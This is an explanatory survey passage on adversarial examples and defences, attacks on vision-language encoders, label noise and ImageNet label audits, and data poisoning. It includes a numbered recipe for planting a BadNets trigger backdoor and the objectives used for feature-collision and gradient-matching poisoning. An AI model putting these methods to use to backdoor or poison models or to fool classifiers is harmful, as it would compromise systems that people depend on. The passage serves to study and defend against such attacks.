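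Jiajun Lu and colleagues objected in 2017 that a car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles. They photographed printed adversarial stop signs from a range of positions and found that most of the signs fooled the image-recognition system from only a few. They concluded that the danger to self-driving cars was small.

Anish Athalye and colleagues developed a method called expectation over transformation. At every step it applies random rotations, distances and lighting to the object and averages the gradients, so the final pattern is optimised to fool the classifier across the whole range. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different positions, an ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. It labelled a baseball coloured to look like an espresso to the classifier "espresso"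 in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. These were white-box attacks, and the pattern on each object was visible.

In 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". The classifier did so in all of their stationary photographs, taken from up to 40 feet (12 metres) away and at several angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked in only two thirds of the stationary photographs.

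In these tests the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture before classifying it. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues showed that two standard detectors still recognised the stickered signs. Eykholt's group then designed new stickers to fool the detector YOLOv2, which missed the sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames. An attacker who knows the system can therefore plan for changes in distance and angle, which limit attacks that ignore them. None of these experiments tested a complete car, which can combine many frames with maps and data from other sensors.

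Tom Brown and colleagues at Google dropped the requirement that the change be subtle. Their adversarial patch (2017) is a printed sticker that fools classifiers when placed beside almost any object. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, against five classifiers at once. In a demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay next to it. A patch had to cover roughly a tenth of the image to work reliably. A picture of a real toaster of the same size was much less effective. The attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene, so anyone could print a patch that someone else had designed. Other researchers adapted the idea to glasses and clothing that interfere with face recognition.

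### Defences that hid the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to give them their original labels. On MNIST, this cut the error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples, and averaging twelve networks gave an error of 91.1%.

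Training on single-step attacks often produced networks that resisted only single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained on PGD examples, and wrote the aim as a bilevel problem:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of [the highest loss within the budget]

PGD approximates the inner part, and ordinary training on the resulting images handles the outer part. With seven attack steps per batch, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal training. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 46% at a budget of 8/255, where ordinary networks score close to zero, but clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 87%. Larger networks did better, presumably because a boundary has to be more complicated to stay far enough from every training image.

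Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

For example, suppose someone rounds both measurements to whole numbers before the fruit classifier scores them. A tiny change then usually leaves the score the same, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But lowering both measurements of the apple at (7, 4) by 1.6 still fools the classifier, because (5.4, 2.4) rounds to (5, 2), which scores −0.25 and counts as a cherry. The attacker can find that direction by including the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the slope.

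Athalye and colleagues used this trick on defences with steps that have no useful gradient. Against defences that altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as for the turtle. For defences that passed the image through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in different variables. Within the limits on perturbation size that the defences' designers had chosen, the attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

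The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy against pixel changes of up to about 8/255, close to the original figure. A variant that trained on examples borrowed from another network kept 15% against changes half that size. Athalye and colleagues warned that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against attacks that are small by a different measure, such as large changes to a few pixels.

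Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence hides its gradients, such as a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case. To show that a defence is sound, its designer has to rule out every successful attack.

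RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry to make comparisons fairer. One of the four uses no gradients. Robust accuracy improved mainly through larger networks, longer training and millions of artificially generated images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 94%. Their network avoided most of the loss in clean accuracy that robust training had caused, but an attacker could still fool it on about one image in four.

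### Vision-language models in 2026

Many current systems describe images in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A typical vision-language model has an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers and a language model that writes text from them. The encoder is often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker can follow the gradient through the encoder as in an ordinary classifier.

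In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested the open model LLaVA with several encoders. The table shows average results on 500 images from each dataset. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions. The attacks are the strongest in the study, with a budget of 8/255.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Questions answered correctly, clean | Questions answered correctly, attacked |
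|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP with adversarial training added afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training on images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training also works here and can reduce performance on clean images only modestly, but even the best version loses more than half of its caption score under attack. The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues kept standard CLIP and adversarially trained the rest of LLaVA, its clean caption score fell to 54.8 and its scores under attack were zero. Adding random noise to each image before use helped the standard model a great deal, even against an attacker who averaged over the noise. It did not protect against attackers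 with full knowledge who adapted to the defence, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only for black-box settings.

The wording of the training data also seems to matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that category names such as "a photo of a dog" are too narrow, and train the encoder with full captions instead. In one of their examples, with a perturbation of at most 2/255, LLaVA described a construction crane as a giraffe when it used either of two earlier robust encoders, but as a crane lifting concrete when it used the caption-trained encoder.

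Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models through their encoders alone, which hold between 1.6% and 18% of each model's weights. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, each model's description of the altered image failed to match its original description in at least 93% of cases. Attempts to make the models describe a different, randomly chosen image had success rates from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so the 93% may include some harmless differences in wording. All four models have fewer than 8 billion weights, and the results may not apply to the much larger commercial systems of 2026.

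Robustness may depend on a small part of the encoder. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a standard CLIP model with parts from an adversarially trained one, starting at the input. Replacing only the first layer raised robust accuracy on one set of photographs from 0% to 55% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and replacing the next component as well raised it to 80.7%. The adversarially trained first layer weakens fine detail and strengthens broad shapes, which blurs away much of the perturbation. Replacing the later layers too added little robustness and lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

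Nie and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly and fixed part of the signal in the first block. This method beat FARE by 10.8 percentage points in clean accuracy and 4.4 in robust accuracy over 16 datasets. Blurring is differentiable, so it doesn't hide the gradient as rounding does.

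## Random, mistaken and disputed labels, 2016 onwards

Most wrong labels are unintentional. A worker may confuse two species of snake, or have to pick one name for a photograph of a cluttered desk. Researchers in the 1980s had worked out how many randomly mislabelled examples a learner could cope with, but they assumed that it chose from a limited list of candidate rules. By 2016 many image classifiers had more weights than training examples, and it was unclear how wrong labels would affect them.

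### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each photograph in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet a random label. Each photograph kept the same label on every pass through the data. Because the labels had no relation to what the photographs showed, a network could fit them only by memorising the images one by one. The researchers used the same training settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results without regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated fits).

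| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The test accuracies for random labels are at chance level. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began fitting them sooner than randomly labelled photographs, possibly because random images differ more from one another.

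The result undermined the usual explanation of why classifiers work on new inputs, which was that they are too limited to fit accidents. Theorists measure this limit with a quantity called Rademacher complexity. It is roughly 0 if even the best rule in a family can't match labels chosen by tossing coins, and 1 if some rule always matches them perfectly. For two categories and m training examples, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

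test error ≤ training error + complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.018. A network that can fit any labels has a complexity of about 1, so even if it makes no training errors, the formula guarantees only that its test error is at most 101.8%. Other measures of a network's flexibility fail in the same way.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against one possible explanation, that networks are effectively much simpler than their number of weights suggests. A simple family of rules would have failed to fit the random labels during training, but the networks fit them.

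Regularisation was another possible explanation for why networks do well on new data. The ImageNet network classified 77.8% of test images correctly with full regularisation and 59.8% with none, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation also did not prevent memorisation, since a network with two common forms of it still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels. AlexNet, however, could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels when large weights were penalised. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new data.

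They also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, and the network in the table had about 1.65 million. The proof reduces each image to a single number, different for every image, and sorts the images by it. It then adds one unit per image, which switches on just below that image's number. The first unit sets the output for the first image, the second corrects the output for the second image without changing the first, and so on. The resulting network is a lookup table, so we have no reason to expect it to give sensible answers on a new photograph.

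A network that can act as a lookup table does not necessarily do so when the labels are true. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights, stopping each time after one pass through the data. With real data, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, whereas random images were all about equally hard. If the network had memorized each real image separately, those images should also have been about equally hard, so the easy ones suggest that it was using patterns shared by many images.

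Arpit and colleagues also found that networks learn these shared patterns first. When only some labels are random, accuracy on correctly labelled new images rises early in training and then falls as the network starts to fit the wrong labels. To measure how complicated the learned boundaries were, the researchers counted the images that had an adversarial example within a fixed distance. Networks trained on noise had many more such images than networks trained on real data, which means that their boundaries ran close to more of the images.

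The same order appears when the wrong labels are real human mistakes. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that contains human annotators' errors. The training examples' gradients in the last layer became more varied while the network was memorising wrong labels and less varied once it had fitted them. When the variety peaked, 94% of the 100 examples that added most to it were mislabelled.

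Networks memorise correctly labelled images too. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ImageNet's ordinary labels and attached a second output layer, which used the network's last inner layer to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each image. The second output layer got about 70% of these labels right, so the inner layer must have held enough detail to tell most of the photographs apart. Penalising the network when the arbitrary labels could be predicted raised its test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered another network's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suspect that memorising helps when a dataset has very few examples of some kinds of image.

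### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones. A network trained on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one still classified 91% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels per correct one, the best network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 5 per correct one, the network's five highest-ranked labels included the true one for 70% of images.

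Counting the labels explains most of this. Suppose there are ten categories and 20 uniformly random labels for every correct one. Each category receives 2 random labels on average, and the true category also receives the correct one, so it has 3 of the 21 labels and each of the other nine has 2. If the network can't distinguish the correct labels from the random ones, its loss is lowest when its confidences match these shares, which are 14.3% for the true category and 9.5% for each of the others. Such a network is never confident, but its top answer is right. With 100 random labels per correct one, the true category still leads by 11 labels to 10.

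Random labels do so little harm because they spread evenly over the categories. An attacker can aim all 20 at one category instead:

| The 20 labels added per correct one | Votes for the true category | Votes for the chosen wrong category | Votes for each other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 random, 1 aimed | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 18 random, 2 aimed | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 aimed | 1 | 20 | 0 |

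When all 20 labels are aimed at one wrong category, it beats the true category by 20 votes to 1, but two aimed labels would have been enough. However many random labels there are, the true category leads by one vote per correct label, so more than one aimed label per correct label reverses the result. An attacker targeting only one kind of image has to win the vote only among similar images.

Rolnick and colleagues assumed that nobody was choosing the errors, but in one experiment they skewed the errors towards particular digits, keeping 20 wrong labels for every correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Whether the wrong digits looked like the right one made little difference.

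A lead of 3 votes to 2 also takes a lot of data to detect. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 examples in total) when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 (510,000 in total) when there were 50. Larger batches helped, probably because averaging over more examples cancels out more of the random labels' effect on the weights. Mislabelled photographs from a different collection did about half as much damage to a CIFAR-10 classifier as mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and images of pure static did none.

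### What survives memorisation

The vote count doesn't always predict the outcome. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) gave 80% of the MNIST training images a random label. Some of these labels were right by chance, so 72% of all labels were wrong. The true digit had 28% of the votes and each other digit 8%, a much bigger lead than 3 to 2. Yet a network trained until it had memorised the labels got only 34% of test images right.

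The same network had peaked above 90% earlier in training. The vote count seems to describe what a network learns before it starts to memorise individual labels. Rolnick's networks may have avoided the later decline because most of their images appeared many times with conflicting labels, which no network can fit all at once. However, a smaller test with separate images gave almost identical results, so this can't be the whole explanation.

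Memorising corrupted labels did not wipe out what the network had learned. For each label, Ketha and Ramaswamy recorded the outputs of an inner layer for all the training images with that label, and found the main directions in which those outputs varied. They then assigned each test image to the label whose directions best matched its own output. This simple method used the same corrupted labels as the network, but classified over 80% of the test digits correctly, compared with 34% for the network. On a set of clothing photographs, the figures were about 75% and 25%. The method was more accurate than the network on at least one layer in every combination they tried except one, a larger network with only 20% of its labels randomised.

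The method also does better than chance on a network with random weights, so some of this success comes from the images and not from training. A follow-up by the same pair, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the network's accuracy and the accuracy recoverable from its best inner layers through training. In most of the networks, both rose together at first. Then the network's accuracy fell steeply, while the recoverable accuracy fell less and levelled off. The researchers also replaced the weights of the final layer with one direction per category, calculated from the layer before it. In most cases this raised test accuracy without further training, although it often failed on the larger network. Much of the harm from memorisation therefore seems to come from how the last layer uses the information it receives.

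In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every MNIST training label with a wrong one, chosen evenly from the other nine digits. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, when guessing would have given 10%. Images of a 7 were never labelled "7", so the network learned not to give them that label, and it had to recognise a 7 fairly reliably to avoid the label so consistently.

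When labels are completely random, an image is no more likely to get its true label than any other, and networks resort to memorising the labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different random starting weights. By the end, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they disagreed increasingly as training went on, while each became more confident. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set of images. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had already used the phrase "one way to learn and N ways to memorize" for this difference.

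Networks do not memorise each label entirely independently, though. Attri and Guth found that a network needed to see each image fewer times when there were more images to memorise. By the formula they fitted to their results, reaching 95% training accuracy takes about 59 passes through 3,125 randomly labelled images, but about 36 passes through 50,000. Attri and Guth could not explain the effect. It also appeared with images of random pixels, so it doesn't depend on anything that photographs have in common.

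*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels sometimes helps it with a later task that has real labels, because the network picks up some properties of the images. At other times it hurts, because the later layers have become too specialised.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Researchers usually test classifiers against labels supplied by people, and some of those labels are wrong. The best-known case is ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. They searched the web for pictures of each noun, using translations to find more. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to say whether each picture showed the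 thing named, and combined several workers' votes. The full collection grew to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Most research uses the contest version, which has 1,000 categories, and tests classifiers on its 50,000 validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public.

Choosing among 1,000 names would have been impractical, so workers judged one proposed label at a time. But Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a worker who sees only one label may accept it because it is plausible, even when another category fits better. Workers accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus.

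Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a trained classifier's confidences to flag labels that might be wrong. Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged label with the classifier's alternative, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches by internet users.

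In CIFAR-10, 54 of the 10,000 test labels failed this check. The best classifiers, which are 99.7% accurate, disagree with only about 30 labels, so they agree with at least 24 that most of the workers didn't accept. The workers often disagreed among themselves about these small, blurry pictures, but differences of a tenth of a percentage point at this level still seem unlikely to measure skill at recognising objects.

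For ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 6% of the validation set. Specialists then spent longer on a sample that included images the classifier had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of these unflagged images. That raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Excluding images for which the given label and the alternative were both right lowers the estimate to roughly 9%.

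Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers on the whole set, but nearly reversed it on the images with a clear correction. On those images, NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of images with a clear correction rose from about 3% to 9%. But the way they chose the images probably exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the suspect ImageNet labels, and a correction counted only if the workers preferred ResNet-50's answer, which favours networks that behave like it.

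Images with several right answers give better evidence that classifiers learn the habits of labellers. Beyer and colleagues had people judge labels proposed by six models, and kept every label that fitted. About 29% of the images that received new labels had more than one, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised everything and picked one of the right answers at random would match the original label on 30% of these photographs, but two of the classifiers tested matched it on 71%. They had learned which object the label was likely to name, which depends more on the search term that found the picture than on recognising the objects in it. Progress on the original labels had also become less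 meaningful. Each point gained on them came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague published the most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators, gave them related categories in groups, and had them draw a box around each object. They found that about 12% of the original validation labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The annotators had to keep revising their instructions as they worked. They needed a policy on whether a toy gun is a gun, and they stopped trying to label every visible object because the objects they found depended on how far each person zoomed in. Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can label a collection of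 this size properly in one pass.

An earlier study of 625 of the categories by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), measured how the corrections affect different kinds of model. The score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%, while the score of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The top two places didn't change, but EfficientNetV2-XL fell from third to fifth. On 1,894 images whose only valid label differed from the original, GPT-4o gave the corrected answer 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

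The new scores are somewhat generous, because they accept any valid label and count every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that have none. The annotators also saw suggestions from models, which may have biased the labels towards model predictions. However, the suggestions were often good. In a test on difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of cases.

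### Labels for people

An audit can settle whether a snake is a sidewinder, but not whether the label "loser" is right for a stranger in a photograph. The contest version of ImageNet avoids this problem almost entirely, because its only categories of people are scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The full version had 2,832 categories of people, taken from WordNet. WordNet covers English as people use it, so it includes slurs, judgements of character and facts that no photograph can show. "Kleptomaniac" and "debtor" were among the categories. The ImageNet team collected pictures for these words as it did for dogs and furniture, by searching the web and asking workers to confirm the results.

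In September 2019 Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of training images, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and put a program called ImageNet Roulette online. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the program looked for faces, passed each one to a classifier trained on ImageNet's categories of people, and drew a box around it with the resulting label. Users shared thousands of results on social media. Some labels were harmless, but the program called one young Black man "wrongdoer, offender" and gave a Guardian journalist of Asian descent a racial slur.

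In their essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen objected to particular labels, such as "alcoholic" on a picture of a young man drinking beer. Their main claim was that a picture of a person has no single correct label, and that any scheme for sorting people by appearance carries the politics of whoever designed it. They compared the practice to physiognomy, the discredited idea that faces reveal character. If they are right, more careful workers or more varied photographs would not solve the problem.

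ImageNet Roulette is good evidence of what the dataset contained, and it shows that ordinary training will reproduce such categories. It is weaker evidence about AI systems in use. Its classifier was built for the artwork, and most of the classifiers that researchers call "trained on ImageNet" were not trained on these categories. Like the digit classifier that labelled random static as numbers, the artwork's classifier had to choose a label from its list for every image. Its label for a visitor's face therefore didn't show that any ImageNet worker or commercial product would have described that person in the same way.

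The ImageNet team had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, and announced its review a few days after the exhibition opened. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues published the details in 2020 as *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They asked twelve graduate students to mark categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, such as sexual orientation and religion. The team then removed 1,593 of the 2,832 categories and about 600,000 images. Online workers rated how easy each remaining category was to picture. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5, so by the team's standard about 94% of the original categories were either unsafe or hard to picture. For the remaining 158, they proposed balancing the images by gender, skin colour and age.

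The two sides agreed that most of the labels should never have been included, but disagreed about the remedy. Yang and colleagues held that filtering would leave a usable set of categories. Crawford and Paglen doubted that any neutral set exists. They also warned that when datasets disappear from the web, other people can no longer study what existing systems learned from them.

The sharpest criticism of Crawford and Paglen came from Michael Lyons, who had made JAFFE, another dataset they used, in the 1990s with the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. JAFFE contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen's essay and exhibition had criticised others for using people's faces without consent. In two articles, in 2020 and 2021, Lyons objected that they had exhibited the JAFFE photographs without asking or telling the people who made them,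 although the terms of use allowed only non-commercial research.

Lyons also disputed the essay's account of JAFFE, which Crawford and Paglen presented as an example of the belief that a face reveals a person's inner emotion and that a label can record it. According to Lyons, the photographs were made to study how people perceive expressions, and nobody assumed that the women felt the emotions they posed. Sixty viewers had rated each photograph for six emotions, so the data recorded how far observers agreed rather than a single label for each face. Misdescribing the dataset is a serious error in an essay about how datasets represent people, but it doesn't affect the essay's findings about ImageNet, whose own creators judged more than half of its categories of people to be unsafe.

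## Hidden triggers and correctly labelled poison, 2017 onwards

In a backdoor attack, the mislabelled images share a trigger pattern, unlike randomly mislabelled images, which have nothing in common for a classifier to learn. The classifier learns to connect the trigger with the wrong label but still classifies ordinary images correctly.

### Planting a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined the risk of letting somebody else train a network. Training can take weeks of computing, so many users pay a cloud company to do it or download a finished network, and then check its accuracy on images of their own. A dishonest trainer can pass this check as follows:

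1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner.
2. Copy some of the training images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Label the copies with the category that triggered images should receive.
4. Train the network on the original images and the copies together.
5. Once the network is in use, add the trigger to any image that it should misclassify.

Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The networks gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time, while their error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger.

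The researchers also trained networks to find and classify American road signs, using triggers the size of a Post-it note. The networks labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed limit signs when the signs carried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for an honestly trained network. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, so a user who checked each category separately might have become suspicious. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They could use any pattern they liked, unlike the people who designed stickers to fool honestly trained networks.

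The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. It then classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor.

An attacker who can only change the data can do much the same. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares random label flips with a trigger on three simple classifiers: a linear softmax classifier, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the answers of 100 decision trees. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square, and every triggered image got the label "0". The table shows the MNIST results with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images poisoned.

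| Classifier | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy after label flips (5 / 10 / 20%) | Clean accuracy with trigger poisoning (5 / 10 / 20%) | Attack success rate of the trigger (5 / 10 / 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 90.1% | 87.7 / 85.9 / 83.0% | 90.1 / 89.8 / 89.8% | 98.6 / 98.9 / 98.8% |
| Linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3 / 80.5 / 79.1% | 83.3 / 84.2 / 82.9% | 99.6 / 99.6 / 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2 / 94.4 / 94.0% | 94.8 / 94.5 / 94.3% | 100 / 100 / 100% |

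The study is small, with 8,000 training images, 2,000 test images and a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the difference between the attacks is much larger. The random forest withstood label flips best, but the trigger worked on it every time. On a similar set of clothing pictures, the trigger's success rate was never below 96.7%.

The linear classifier shows why a trigger reduces clean accuracy so little. The corner pixels of an ordinary MNIST digit are black and have value 0, so their weights add nothing to the digit's scores. Training can make these weights as large as the triggered images require without changing the answer for any ordinary digit.

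### Poison with correct labels

A person who checked the BadNets training images would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack that would pass this check. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of an aeroplane, t, as a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a frog, b, and looks for an altered version x that minimises

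‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of feature values that the network computes just before its last layer, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Making the first term small gives the poisoned image nearly the same features as the aeroplane, which is why this method is called feature collision. Making the second term small keeps the image looking like the frog, so that a person will label it "frog". β sets the balance between the two terms.

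The last layer of the network is a linear classifier that works on the features. If its weights are w and the poisoned image is p, then

score(t) = score(p) + w · (f(t) − f(p))

The final term is close to zero because the features are nearly equal. Retraining the last layer changes the weights until the network classifies p as a frog, and it then classifies the aeroplane as a frog too. The aeroplane is not in the training set, so this error does not add to the training loss.

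Shafahi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network to tell dogs from fish. They made 1,099 attempts, each with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. Every attempt succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer, and accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 points. The layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could always fit the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues caution that attacks on other tasks will not generally succeed every time.

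A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained every layer. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, they blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image and used 50 such images, each made from a different photograph. They then got a chosen bird labelled "dog" in about 60% of trials. The blend had an opacity of 30%, which can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255. This change is often hard to see in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, but it is far larger than the limit used in most later attacks.

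### Matching gradients

If the victim trains the whole network from random starting weights, the attacker has no fixed features to collide with. Choosing the best poison is a bilevel problem, as in the 2012 attack on support vector machines, and solving it exactly would mean following a deep network through all of its training, which is far too slow. In *MetaPoison* (2020), W. Ronny Huang and colleagues approximated the solution by looking only a few training steps ahead. They were the first to use correctly labelled images to poison networks trained from scratch, but their method needed about as much computing as 8,900 passes through the training data.

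That estimate comes from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, who found a cheaper way. An attacker who could add the target to the training set with the wrong label would succeed easily, because training would move the weights towards that label. Call the gradient from this forbidden example gₜ. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, gₚ, points in the same direction, by maximising

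(gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ × ‖gₚ‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. When they do, a training step that lowers the loss on the poisoned images also makes the wrong label more likely for the target. The attacker calculates the changes for one trained network and relies on them also working on networks with other starting weights. Geiping and colleagues found that the alignment with the target's gradient stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network but was negative in a clean one.

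People often shift and flip training images at random to add variety. This cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose back to 91% when the attacker accounted for random shifts and flips in calculating the poison. With 1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16/255 of the full range, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on one common network, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and about 1% for feature collision.

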